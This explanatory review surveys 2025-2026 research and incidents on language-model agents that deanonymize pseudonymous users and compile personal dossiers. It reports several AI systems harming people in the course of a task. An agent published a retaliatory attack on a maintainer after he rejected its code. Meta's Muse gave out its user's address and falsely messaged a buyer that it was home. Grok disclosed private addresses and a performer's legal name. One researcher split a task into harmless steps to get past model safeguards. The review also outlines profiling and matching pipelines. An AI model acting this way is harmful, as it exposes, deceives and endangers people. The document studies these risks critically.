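In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) describe AutoProfiler, a system they first released in 2025. They modelled it on offender profiling, in which police build a description of an unknown suspect.

Four agents divide the work. The Strategist decides what to do next. The Retriever downloads the user's posts, ten at a time. The Extractor looks for personal facts and records each one with up to three possible values, the evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5. The Summarizer compares the new facts with the existing profile, removes duplicates and resolves contradictions. The cycle repeats until no posts are left. Because the Strategist and the Summarizer keep a compact profile instead of every old post, the system can process more than 1,500 comments by one person.

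Du and colleagues ran AutoProfiler with GPT-4 on 250 very active Reddit users, who averaged 857 posts and comments in five months. It compiled about 86 facts per person. In an example based on real posts, a user discussing cars reveals his height by remarking that a small sports car doesn't suit someone who is 6 feet 5 inches tall. Fewer than 5 percent of the users gave away a direct identifier, such as a name, but far more revealed where they lived, what they had studied, or details of their health and families.

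Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of these facts. They agreed with every fact that had a confidence score of 4 or 5, as 98 percent of the facts did. But they could not confirm the facts with the Reddit users, so the check shows only that the system rarely inferred more from the posts than a careful person would. In a stricter test on 300 invented people with known characteristics, AutoProfiler was right about occupation 95.4 percent of the time and about income 75.6 percent of the time. The method from the 2023 study scored 73.9 and 66.7 percent with the same model.

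The researchers also tested whether a profile could reveal a name. They took the 100 most-followed people on Twitter, masked the names, places and organizations in their tweets, and had AutoProfiler profile them. GPT-4 then named the right person from 92 percent of the profiles, compared with 72 percent when the Extractor worked without the other three agents. The researchers made the test easier by telling GPT-4 that each person was a well-known public figure. A model's training text contains a great deal about celebrities but little or nothing about most Reddit users.

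AutoProfiler took about 30 seconds to profile a Twitter user, at a cost of $0.59. Du and colleagues estimate that a person would take about an hour and cost $30 in wages, which is 120 times as long and 50 times as expensive. The hour is a rough estimate from their own attempts, because they did not want to show people's profiles to hired workers.

For ordinary users, the researchers left the final step out of the system, partly for ethical reasons, and tried it by hand. They took the ten Reddit users who looked easiest to identify and searched LinkedIn for people who fitted the inferred facts. Between one and five people fitted each profile, compared with between 37 and 89 for the facts that the 2023 method had inferred.

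For one Reddit user, only one candidate matched on location, occupation, education and sex, and that candidate's age and language also fit. Nobody confirmed that this was the right person, and the account's owner may not use LinkedIn.

Du and colleagues also report that users who discuss sensitive matters tend to reveal less that could identify them, but this result follows largely from how the researchers scored the facts. They scored each type of fact for sensitivity and for how identifying it is, and the two rankings are almost exact opposites. Secrets score 10 for sensitivity and 1 for identifiability, while direct identifiers score 1 and 10. A user with a high average on one scale will therefore nearly always have a low average on the other.

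### An agent that names Hacker News users

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built an agent that identifies the people behind pseudonymous accounts. They needed accounts whose owners they could verify without unmasking anyone who was hiding, so they chose 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn pages in their public profiles.

A language model summarized each person's posts and deleted anything that would directly identify them, such as their name, personal website and usernames. It kept employers, universities, locations, interests and the names of colleagues. The agent received this summary, searched the web, and either named somebody or gave no answer. The researchers repeated the test with two small groups of Reddit users and with redacted interviews that Anthropic had published.

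| Source of the description | People | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 67% | 90% |
| Reddit, academic forums | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit, career advice forum | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 25% | 90% |
| Interviews with scientists | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 | 27% | 82% |

The published counts for Hacker News add up to 337, so the outcome for one person is missing. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Counting the failures, each correct name on Hacker News cost roughly $1.50 to $6. Lermen and colleagues write that the same work could take a human investigator hours, but they report no timed comparison.

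The Reddit groups are too small for precise estimates, but recall on the career forum may have been low because many users' comments were about software work in general and mentioned no employer or project once the model had removed direct identifiers. How much an agent can find seems to depend heavily on what people post.

This is also the main reason for caution about the Hacker News result. People who link to their LinkedIn page in their profile have no reason to avoid mentioning where they work, unlike people who want to stay hidden. The model that prepared the descriptions deleted names and links, but the descriptions still reflected how openly these people had written. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their test accounts were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones.

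Careful users may still make mistakes, and an agent can read years of their posts looking for one. Daniel Paleka, one of the researchers, said in CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online* that "this security model is now broken" for people whose safety depends on nobody spending hours or days investigating them. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, added that using one account for a long time makes that account easier to link to others. Both statements are reasonable as advice, but the experiments did not measure how often an agent would identify people who were trying to avoid being found.

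### Scientists in redacted interviews

The interviews come closer to a real case, because Anthropic had redacted them before anyone planned an experiment. In December 2025, the company published 1,250 interviews, 125 of them with scientists, in which its AI interviewer asked professionals about their use of AI. It asked the scientists to describe a recent project from first idea to finished work. Few people work on the same narrow problem with the same methods, so a good description of a project can identify a researcher almost as well as a name.

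Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, had a model select the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work. An agent then searched the web for each publication and rated its confidence in the match. Li split the task into harmless-looking steps to get past the model's safeguards. The agent reported very high confidence for seven interviews. Li compared these with the publications and accepted six of the matches. For the seventh, the scientist's main project had probably not been published yet. An attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

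A match to a paper with five authors leaves five possible interviewees. Some of Li's matches were theses, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee.

Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent, which did not split the task into steps, on interviews with 33 scientists who had talked about past research. They judged that it had identified nine and was wrong about two. Its success rate was almost the same as Li's, at 27 percent (9 of 33) compared with 25 percent (6 of 24). They describe the result as 50 percent more matches than Li found, but they also tried more interviews. As a share of all 125 scientists, they matched 7 percent and Li matched 5 percent.

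Nobody knows how many of these matches are correct. The researchers compared interviews with academic profiles and publications, but no scientist confirmed being the person named. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, also counted six identifications among the same scientists, but could not tell whether they were the same six as Li's, because neither team reveals names. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports that repeated runs disagreed in at most 2 of 17 cases. This agreement is only weak evidence that the matches are correct, since an agent can repeat a mistake.

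Li told Anthropic about the matches one day after it released the interviews, and suggested that it take the interviews down and ask participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to publication and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Participants may have understood the arrangement differently, since the script for the general workforce interviews included the promise that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". By January 8, 2026, Anthropic had clarified the dataset's description but left the interviews online.

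The matches could cause harm even though the scientists were only discussing AI at work. Some criticized colleagues or doubted their own technical skills. Others described uses of AI that their employer or a journal might not allow.

### A follow-up with known answers

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and accepted 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. These matches are also unconfirmed.

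To measure accuracy properly, Wen and Li had a model write 822 artificial interviews, each using facts about a real person who had volunteered their identity in a Reddit question-and-answer session. The best models named the right person in 47 to 48 percent of the interviews. Among answers rated high-confidence by the model that gave them, the six strongest set-ups were right 89 to 97 percent of the time, so a user could discard most of the wrong answers without checking them. As with Hacker News, the people in this test had chosen to be public.

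Three open-weight models could name 15 to 28 percent of the people without web search, because they had retained facts about those people from training. Search still made a large difference. Once the right person appeared in a search result, the agents identified them 91 percent of the time, so the hard part was getting that person into the results. When agents failed despite having the right person in their results, they named someone else 82 percent of the time.

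Wen and Li also tried software that masks names and places, like the tool that had done little to prevent inferences in the 2023 study. They masked 143 interviews in which at least one set-up had identified the person. At least one set-up still identified the person in 85 percent of them.

### Identification that nobody asked for

In all the experiments so far, researchers told the agent to identify someone. Ko and colleagues tested whether agents also identify people while doing other work. They gave models two small tables of invented records, one with names or customer numbers and one without, and exactly one person appeared in both. In one version of the task, the user asked only for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write product reviews also spend more.

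Claude 4.5 linked the shared person's records in 46 of 60 such cases, o4-mini in 24 and GPT-5 in 8. The tables had only ten rows each, which made the link easy to find. Still, an office worker who asked for a sales analysis could receive an anonymous reviewer's name without wanting it.

The same team gave an agent 30 masked ChatGPT conversations, and it identified one person. The rate is low, but the identification is unusually well verified because the researchers knew the people who wrote the conversations, at most 12 in all, and could confirm the name.

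### Matching accounts in bulk

An agent that searches the open web is hard to study. Lermen and colleagues could not tell how much of its success came from the model and how much from the search engine. They therefore built another method, which compares people within a fixed collection of profiles and works in four stages:

1. **Extract.** A model condenses each person's posts into a short summary of facts and interests.
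2. **Search.** Software turns every summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then shortlists the profiles closest to the target.
3. **Reason.** A model compares the shortlisted profiles with the target and picks the likeliest one, or none. In some tests, a stronger model then checks the choice.
4. **Calibrate.** Each match receives a confidence score or a rank, and the user decides how confident a match must be before the method gives an answer.

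In the main test, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A stalker who knows the victim's identity and wants to find their anonymous account would face the same task. For comparison, the researchers adapted a technique that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov had used in 2008 to match supposedly anonymous Netflix film ratings with public reviews.

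The table shows recall when the confidence threshold is set so that 90, 98 or 99 percent of the answers are correct.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique from 2008 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search only | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search and brief reasoning | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| Search and extended reasoning | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

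Reasoning helps most when few mistakes are acceptable. If only one answer in 100 may be wrong, search alone finds about 43 of the 987 people, while search with extended reasoning finds about 445. Embeddings are good at producing a shortlist, but the closest profile often belongs to someone else, such as another engineer in the same city. A model that reads both summaries may rule out that profile because the dates of a job don't match.

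The 45.1 percent figure is less certain than it looks. In an experiment that varied the number of candidates, Lermen and colleagues got 33.0 percent at the same precision with the same 89,000 accounts. A possible reason is that 99 percent precision allows only four wrong answers alongside 445 correct ones, so one or two confident mistakes can shift the threshold a lot. Both figures are still far above the result for search alone.

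The method did much worse when people revealed less. In another test, the researchers split the comments of 9,781 Reddit users into those from a large film forum and those from smaller ones, and tried to match the two halves using only opinions about films. They matched 8.5 percent of the users at 90 percent precision. The rate rose from 3.1 percent for people who had mentioned one film in both halves to 48.1 percent for those who had mentioned ten or more.

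Ko and colleagues repeated the Netflix experiment with general-purpose agents. Given two slightly altered ratings from one person and a pool of 1,000 users, GPT-5 found the right user 79 percent of the time and Claude 4.5 did so 53 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the original technique. Neither agent needed a specialist to write a matching program, a requirement that had been one of the obstacles to such attacks.

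### When most accounts have no findable owner

Everyone in the Hacker News tests had a public profile that led to their real name. On a real forum, many people have left too little information for anyone to identify them, but an agent may still name somebody. Its answers can therefore be much less reliable than in the tests, even if the agent works just as well.

Suppose someone runs an agent on 10,000 accounts, of which 1,000 have an owner who can be found. Suppose also that it finds 67 percent of those owners and gives a wrong name for 7.4 percent of all 10,000 accounts, the same rates as on Hacker News, where it got 25 of 338 wrong.

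| Accounts | Number | Correct name | Wrong name | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner can be found | 1,000 | 670 | 74 | 256 |
| Owner cannot be found | 9,000 | 0 | 666 | 8,334 |
| All | 10,000 | 670 | 740 | 8,590 |

The agent gives 1,410 names, and 670 of them are right:

670 ÷ (670 + 740) = 47.5%

Precision has fallen from 90 to about 48 percent, and the agent has attached 740 accounts to people who do not own them.

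The 7.4 percent is an assumption, because the Hacker News test included only people who could be found. Lermen and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated attacker should not make more wrong guesses about an average account than about their test accounts. In their own results, however, the agent gave a wrong name for 20 percent of the people from academic forums on Reddit and 3 percent of those from the career forum. Using these rates instead of 7.4 percent would change the precision in the illustration to about 25 and 71 percent, respectively.

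Lermen and colleagues also analysed this effect, using the four-stage method rather than the web agent. They split each Reddit user's history into an earlier and a later half, at least a year apart, and tried to match the halves. They tested 5,000 users whose other half was in the collection and 5,000 whose other half was not, then calculated precision for different mixtures of the two groups. Their formula is like the illustration above but uses a separate error rate for each group.

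Their attacker, however, can respond to a low base rate by giving fewer answers, only those with higher confidence. On this analysis, even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, the method could still find about 9 percent of the users who have a match while keeping its precision at 90 percent.

That last claim goes further than the data can support. To reach 90 percent precision in such a population, the method could wrongly match only about one in a million of the users who have no match. The researchers tested 5,000 such users, too few to measure an error this rare. Even with no errors among those 5,000, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6 in 10,000, and then fewer than 2 percent of the names it gave would be right. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates vary widely when matches are this rare.

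The analysis is more convincing when matches are less rare. If one user in ten has a match and the method finds 40 percent of those matches, it can wrongly match about one in 200 of the other users and still have nine out of ten of its proposed matches be correct. A sample of 5,000 is large enough to measure that error rate.

In a test on real search records, researchers found very few of the people they looked for. The European Commission has ordered Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share anonymized search records with competitors. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) tried to find the searches of 98,501 real people, many of whom had attended events such as conferences. They compiled profiles from public sources, with help from language models, and sent suspected matches to Google for checking.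 They found 0.094 percent of the people, about 93 in total.

This was harder than identifying the owner of a forum account, because the records had gone through extensive anonymization and the team did not know which of its targets were in them. But Google's checks make the result more dependable than the interview matches, which rest on the researchers' own judgement. As d'Entremont and colleagues point out, unverified matches can make an attack look more successful than it is. Each confirmed match in the search records took about three hours of work on average and cost €105, which the team considers too little to deter an attacker.

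Low precision is less of an obstacle for someone who already has a few suspects. Suppose a head teacher believes one of ten staff members runs an anonymous account that complains about the school. When Lermen and colleagues gave their method only ten candidates, it found the right account 90 percent of the time at 90 percent precision, compared with 55 percent for 89,000 candidates. In that test, the right account was always among the candidates. If none of the ten staff members runs the account, the method should give no answer, but it may pick the closest match.

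## 2025 and 2026: cases outside the laboratory

Since late 2025, members of an internet forum known for harassment have used AI services to compile reports on private people. In other cases, an agent exposed or attacked someone, apparently without its user having planned it. These cases have no control groups, and some rest largely on one person's account, but they affected people who had not volunteered for a study. The user's intent matters for prevention, because refusing a harasser's request does not stop an assistant from giving its own user's address to a stranger.

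### Doxxing services on an anonymous forum

In 2026 Open Measures, which makes tools for monitoring harmful content online, investigated AI services that users of an anonymous far-right forum had built for doxxing. According to Antipov (2026), Open Measures found discussions of at least three, all of which had appeared since October 2025. It withheld the services' names to avoid advertising them. Antipov's *Доксинг по кнопке и без опыта* ("Push-button doxxing, no experience needed") summarizes the findings in Russian.

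The developers connected existing language models to databases of leaked data and to search tools, rather than training their own models. A user enters a name or another starting point, and the service looks for email addresses, online accounts, locations and IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection).

The first service could look up many people at once. Its developer offered it to other forum members, who tried it on real targets. The developer asked them to report bugs and gradually added features they suggested. Another service appeared in March 2026. Its creator called it a fully autonomous doxxing agent and claimed it could produce a complete dossier from a single request.

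Open Measures found finished reports on at least four private people, so the services did produce dossiers, although the developer had reason to exaggerate when showing off to a forum. Open Measures also found mentions of the tools on a second forum and in a channel on the chat platform Discord.

These services have access to leaked data, whereas the agents in the experiments searched the open web or worked on material that researchers supplied. A leak can contain details that no public page shows, such as the private email address somebody used to register with a shop, so the published success rates are a poor guide to what these services can find. An IP address usually reveals only a town or region, not a specific house.

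Forum members warned that the models could mix up different people or add invented details. The agents in the experiments made similar mistakes. In the 101-person email trial, for example, 4 percent of the profiles described the wrong person. Antipov points out that a false report can start a campaign against someone unconnected to the matter. Accurate reports expose their subjects to stalking, threats and hoax calls that bring armed police to the door. The forum's members often target activists, people who publish online and members of minorities.

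Open Measures regards the services as a new stage of online harassment, because participants in earlier campaigns had to search dozens of sources by hand. That is plausible, but nobody has reported how many facts in the four dossiers were right, or whether the forum now targets more people than before. Open Measures also has a commercial interest, because its products are for monitoring sites of this kind, and *In 2026, New Threats Are Emerging on 6 Platforms* advises corporate security teams to monitor them.

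Antipov does not identify the language models that the services use. A commercial provider could cut off access once it noticed the services using its models, but no company could do so if the models are open-weight.

Other developers offer similar tools to the public without sharing the forum's aims. In 2025 the developer of a new website claimed it could find the comments a person had left on YouTube videos and use AI to infer the person's likely location, languages and politics. The developer said the tool was for police, but anyone could sign up, according to 404 Media's *Developer Builds Tool That Scrapes YouTube Comments*. The website grew out of a tool for investigating the usernames of an online game's players. Staab and colleagues had warned of such inferences in 2023, when they had GPT-4 guess where Reddit users lived.

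### An agent's attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. Maintainers decide which outside contributions to accept, and in February 2026 he rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then researched him and published an attack of about 1,100 words on its own blog. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his website, The Shamblog, Shambaugh describes the attack as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. The submission, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours.

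The agent's operator let it run for six more days before coming forward anonymously. The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running agents, in an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had told it to look for projects, answer comments and blog about its work, on a schedule it managed itself. The operator's messages to the agent were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment, they usually told it to respond without asking them. They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before publication, and that once the complaints came in they only told the agent to "act more professional".

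The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a programming god and instructed it not to back down when it was right, to champion free speech and not to leak private information. Shambaugh was struck mainly by how ordinary the file was, because it contained no trick for getting around a model's safeguards and no instruction to harm anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when two of the more combative lines were added.

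Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave odds for each.

| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence he cites |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without instructions or approval | 75% | The research and writing were too fast for a person, and the style differs from the operator's |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could have sent messages at any time, and has not released full activity logs |
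| A person wrote it or prompted a chatbot by hand, and there was no agent | 5% | People often pose as agents. One study attributed an estimated 54% of activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to humans |

The speed and style are good evidence against the third explanation but do little to separate the first two. They indicate that a model wrote the post, but the operator could have ordered it in one short message. The evidence that nobody ordered it is weaker, and consists largely of the operator's word, comments in which the agent wrote that guidance came only afterwards, and the apology, which would be odd from somebody trying to stir up trouble. A reader who commented on the post doubted that the agent had acted alone, because the attack differed so much in tone from the rest of its blog. Somebody also launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story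 spreading, which would have given the operator a motive, although Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists. His odds are a reasonable guess, but outsiders can check little of the evidence for the gap between 75 and 20 percent.

Shambaugh thinks the degree of autonomy matters little to the public, because such attacks are now "cheap to produce, hard to trace, and effective". That is fair for the person attacked, but the degree of autonomy matters more for prevention. A model could have refused an operator's order to attack, but if the operator gave no such order, there was no harmful request to refuse, and the protection would have had to come from something else, such as a rule that a person must approve whatever an agent publishes about a named individual.

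The agent was hard to trace partly because its operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent did. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them. At his request, GitHub, where the agent had submitted its code, was to keep the agent's account as a public record. The account is no longer active.

The agent posted under its own invented name, so it did not impersonate anyone. But the case showed how a model can turn research on a stranger into a public accusation. According to The Shamblog, the agent's posts contained obvious factual errors, but a reader who knew nothing about Shambaugh would have had trouble spotting them.

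### A stranger at the door

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let an AI agent deal with buyers for a keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. He was experimenting with Muse, an agent that Meta had launched that month. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that within a day Muse had agreed on a price with a stranger, told him Robb's address and arranged a pickup. When the buyer arrived late that night, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account.

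Robb was not there. The buyer waited for about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard. Robb learned about the visit from Muse afterwards. "That really baffled me," he said of the false message (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*). He and the buyer later made up.

It took longer to establish whether Muse had done anything it was not allowed to do. David Singleton, an executive at Meta's AI division, first replied that Meta had examined similar reports and consistently found that Muse followed instructions and asked for permission correctly. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, cautioned that Robb's screenshots could not settle the question.

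The later accounts largely agree on the facts. Robb had given Muse his building's address as the pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, which let Muse send replies without asking each time. He assumed Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or inviting anyone over. After reviewing the activity with Meta, he learned that the permission covered a reply template containing the address, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Singleton said Meta had found "no breach of privacy controls".

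Even if that is true, the controls can still be inadequate. One setting covered both saying whether the keyboard was still for sale and telling a stranger where its owner lived. The buyer only wanted a keyboard, but a stalker could have asked the same question. Meta describes separate checks for some other actions, such as sending email and making purchases, so it could presumably add one for sharing an address or arranging a meeting.

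Robb has since told Muse to consult him before it agrees to a pickup, and he says Meta plans to make the permission request clearer. A clearer request would help users who read it, but they would still decide only once, before any buyer had written. Asking users to confirm each visit would be safer but less convenient, and if agents ask too often, users may approve everything out of habit.

The message about being home can't be explained by a permission setting. Muse was allowed to reply, but its message was untrue and left the buyer standing outside. The message was also impersonation in the ordinary sense, since it came from Robb's real account and the buyer had no reason to think anyone else had written it. Impostors usually have to steal access to an account, but Muse already had access to Robb's.

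Agents like Muse also hold private facts that a web search would not find. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press that the risk depends on "which keys you hand over". Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto added that a user who withdraws an agent's access to a credit card account cannot take back the transactions it has already read. An agent that reads someone's inbox also reads messages from friends and colleagues who have not agreed to this.

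Before the launch, Meta employees reported that the agent had got around restrictions and exposed users' photos, according to TechCentral's *Meta’s new AI agent can spend your money on your behalf* (2026). In June 2026, hackers had also claimed to have taken over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to change the email address on file, according to Techdirt's *Whoops* (2026).

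### Chatbots that gave out home addresses

Ordinary chatbots have sometimes supplied private people's home addresses, so someone looking for one may not need a special service. In December 2025, journalists at Futurism, a technology news site, asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, about 33 people who were not public figures. Grok gave a correct and current home address for at least 10 of them. The journalists used very short requests and met "astonishingly scant pushback". *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, reports the test.

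Ten out of 33 is a recall of 30 percent. With so few names, the true rate for similar people could plausibly be from about 17 to 47 percent. The count alone is not enough to calculate precision.

The KAIST agents had found correct office addresses for about nine in ten professors, but universities publish those. Grok's 30 percent rate for home addresses is in some ways more worrying, because the people had no public role that would give a stranger a reason to know where they lived. The test also required no technical skill beyond typing a name into a chatbot.

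Sherman calls the problem "data broker-driven doxxing" and urges chatbot companies to stop contributing to it. Brokers were already selling home addresses, but with Grok, users did not have to find and pay a broker.

Other chatbots besides Grok have also revealed personal information. In May 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that AI systems had given people real phone numbers and home addresses from outdated or obscure web pages. RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude leak personal data* (2026) summarizes the investigation. An old page that nobody reads is an example of practical obscurity, and its owner may have forgotten that it exists. Phone companies also reassign numbers, so calls to a number from an outdated page may reach someone who never had anything to do with the page.

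According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443*, in February 2026 Grok publicly gave the legal name and date of birth of an adult performer who works under a stage name, though nobody had asked for this information. Linking a performer's stage name to their legal name can put them in danger. Ko and colleagues had seen similar behavior in the laboratory, where models linked anonymous records to named people during an ordinary analysis.

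Harassment reportedly followed, including accounts that impersonated her. This is close to the full path from exposed facts to impersonation, but people rather than AI agents created the false accounts, as far as anyone has reported. The AI Incident Database lists the disclosure only as having "allegedly" contributed to the doxxing and harassment. Somebody could have found her name elsewhere, and the order of events alone doesn't show whether that happened.

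### Why nobody knows how common this is

None of these cases can be used to calculate how common such misuse is. The four dossiers that Open Measures found are a minimum for one forum, since the count would miss any that members shared privately. Futurism's test measured how often Grok supplied an address when journalists asked for one, but not how often stalkers ask or how many of them then go to the person's home.

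The best-documented victims were unusually well placed to record what happened to them. Robb publishes reviews for a living, and his posts about Muse spread widely. Shambaugh had a blog and could read the evidence the agent left on GitHub. Most people have neither an audience nor that expertise. One reader commented on Shambaugh's post that they had just deleted a social media page because a stalker had programmed 300 bots with their personal information to insult them. The comment is anonymous and can't be checked, which is probably typical of how such experiences come to light, if they do at all.

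Victims often cannot tell whether AI was involved. A woman who receives a threatening letter has no way of knowing whether the sender got her address from an AI agent, a data broker or a former colleague. Official statistics, such as the FBI's figures on account takeovers, rarely show whether AI was used.

These problems all tend to hide cases, but press coverage can make cases seem more common than they are. The press would not normally report that a buyer turned up at the wrong time after a misunderstanding between two people, or that a harasser compiled a dossier by hand, but either event may get worldwide coverage if an AI agent was involved. Meta said it had looked into similar reports before, which suggests that Robb was not the first to complain. However, the company published neither the number nor the details of those reports, so its statement is little help in estimating how often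 agents arrange visits that their users did not expect.

AI companies are better placed to count misuse, because requests to their models pass through their own servers, and they have published cases they detected. These cases are also an incomplete record, because a company sees only its own share of an operation that uses several providers, as MJ Rathbun's did, and cannot see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. It also has to guess users' intent.

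No agent in these cases both looked up a stranger and wrote in that stranger's name, though the KAIST researchers had shown in 2024 that this was possible. The doxxing services only compiled dossiers, MJ Rathbun attacked a real person under an invented name, and Muse impersonated its own user. Successful impersonations might go unrecorded, because the people they deceived would still believe the messages were genuine.

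## December 2026: agents compared with professional investigators

In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) had an agent write dossiers on about 140 volunteers. The researchers could check these dossiers with the people described, which nobody outside the harassment forum could do with the forum's dossiers. The agent matched the score of three professional investigators at about one eighteenth of the cost.

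Three of the four researchers had worked on the Hacker News study by Lermen and colleagues, in which an agent started with an anonymous account and tried to find the owner's name. The new agent starts with a name and enough detail to distinguish the person from others who share it. It then searches, compares what it finds, checks its guesses against more sources and writes a report, with almost no human help.

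The agent had no access to closed government or company systems and used only sources that anyone can query. According to Antipov, these included social media, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, some of which search data from past leaks.

### Eighty-eight questions about seven people

For the comparison, the researchers set 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, covering their family ties, romantic relationships, where they lived and other personal details. The investigators charged an average of $72 an hour and could use their normal tools, including paid databases and AI services.

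| | Average cost per person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators, about four hours | $284 | 55% |
| Agent, smaller budget | $16 | about 55% |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The investigators' $284 is almost exactly four hours' pay, so nearly all of the saving is in labour. The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators managed to answer.

The test covered only seven people, so one volunteer whose family shares an unusual amount of information could shift the result by several points. Unlike in their usual work, the investigators could not interview witnesses, visit places or use some of their online sources. They had four hours, and might have done better with two more days, just as the agent's score rose by 23 points when its budget grew. The test is therefore good evidence that an agent can replace several hours of online research, but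 it does not show that agents are better investigators.

### Dossiers read by the people they describe

The full dossiers were longer and more expensive than the answers to the questions. On average, each had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100 to produce. Of the roughly 140 volunteers, 89 read theirs to the end and filled in a questionnaire. They rated the dossiers' accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average.

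This is a better check than most earlier studies had because the people who judged the facts knew them best, although some may have been reluctant to confirm embarrassing ones.

About 80 percent of the participants found at least one fact that they considered extremely hard to discover, and the median number of surprising findings was 11. One dossier gave the dates of two romantic relationships and showed that they overlapped. The participant confirmed this and said it exposed an affair they thought they had hidden well, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026) ("AI can already dox everyone"), a Chinese account of the study. Another dossier revealed a family tie to a senior military officer that the participant had not disclosed. Others mentioned a relative in a psychiatric institution and a father's disappearance years earlier, which most of the participant's friends did not know about.

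The agent also found home addresses, reconstructed past travel and linked anonymous accounts to their owners. One participant was sure that their address appeared nowhere online and concluded that the agent had worked it out. It may have, but the participant could not know what every commercial or leaked database held about them.

Some of the clues came from posts by relatives or friends, and others from technical traces, such as timestamps that suggest a time zone. Even a participant who was careful about their own posts could not have removed most of these clues. In the questionnaire, 27 percent of respondents rated the potential harm from disclosure as high.

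The participants' median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce a comparable dossier, and 12 percent doubted that a specialist could do it. At the investigators' hourly rate, 30 hours would cost about $2,200, or 22 times as much as the agent. This ratio is less reliable than the one from the 88 questions, because most people have never investigated anyone and have little basis for an estimate. Much of the 30 hours might also be spent writing 12,800 words, which a stalker who only wants an address does not need.

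The study went through an ethics review, the volunteers gave informed consent, and the researchers have not released the agent. But the relative in the psychiatric institution and the former partners also appear in the dossiers, and a volunteer cannot consent for them. Any realistic study of this kind has this problem, because much of what can be found out about a person concerns other people.

### Errors in nearly every dossier

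Almost 97 percent of the participants found at least one mistake. The dossiers were so long that even a low error rate would produce this result. In a detailed analysis of the dossiers on 20 volunteers, about 3 percent of the claims were false and another 2 percent were impossible to settle. If every claim had a 3 percent chance of being false, a dossier with 115 claims would already have a 97 percent chance of containing an error:

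1 − 0.97¹¹⁵ ≈ 0.97

A text of 12,800 words probably contains more claims than that.

In one dossier, the agent mistook a family cat's Facebook page for the profile of the participant's sister. In another, it wrongly accused the participant of exaggerating their achievements, an accusation the participant said could destroy a career. According to 爱范儿, 13 percent of the false claims assessed in the study could have caused serious harm.

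In a dossier of 300 claims, about one every 43 words, nine would be false, and on average about one of those nine could do serious damage. A landlord or employer would have trouble spotting it because almost everything around it is true.

The same error rate would matter little to an impersonator, who needs only a few facts. If a message used five claims picked at random, the chance that all five were correct would be about 86 percent (0.97⁵). The impersonator could improve those odds by choosing facts that several sources confirm.

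### Who volunteers for a dossier

People who let researchers investigate them are probably less worried about privacy than most. Somebody hiding from a violent former partner is unlikely to sign up, and may have spent years removing the traces the agent relied on. The study therefore provides little evidence about the people who would be in most danger if someone found their address.

Some of the volunteers may also have been easier to investigate than the average person. The agent drew on traces of programming work, and at least one volunteer had written an academic paper. Programmers and academics leave more information online than people in many other jobs. Similarly, in 2024 the KAIST team's agents found much less about students than about their professors.

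About a third of the volunteers did not complete the questionnaire, which could skew the results in either direction. Some may have given up because their dossier was dull or inaccurate, and others because it was too upsetting.

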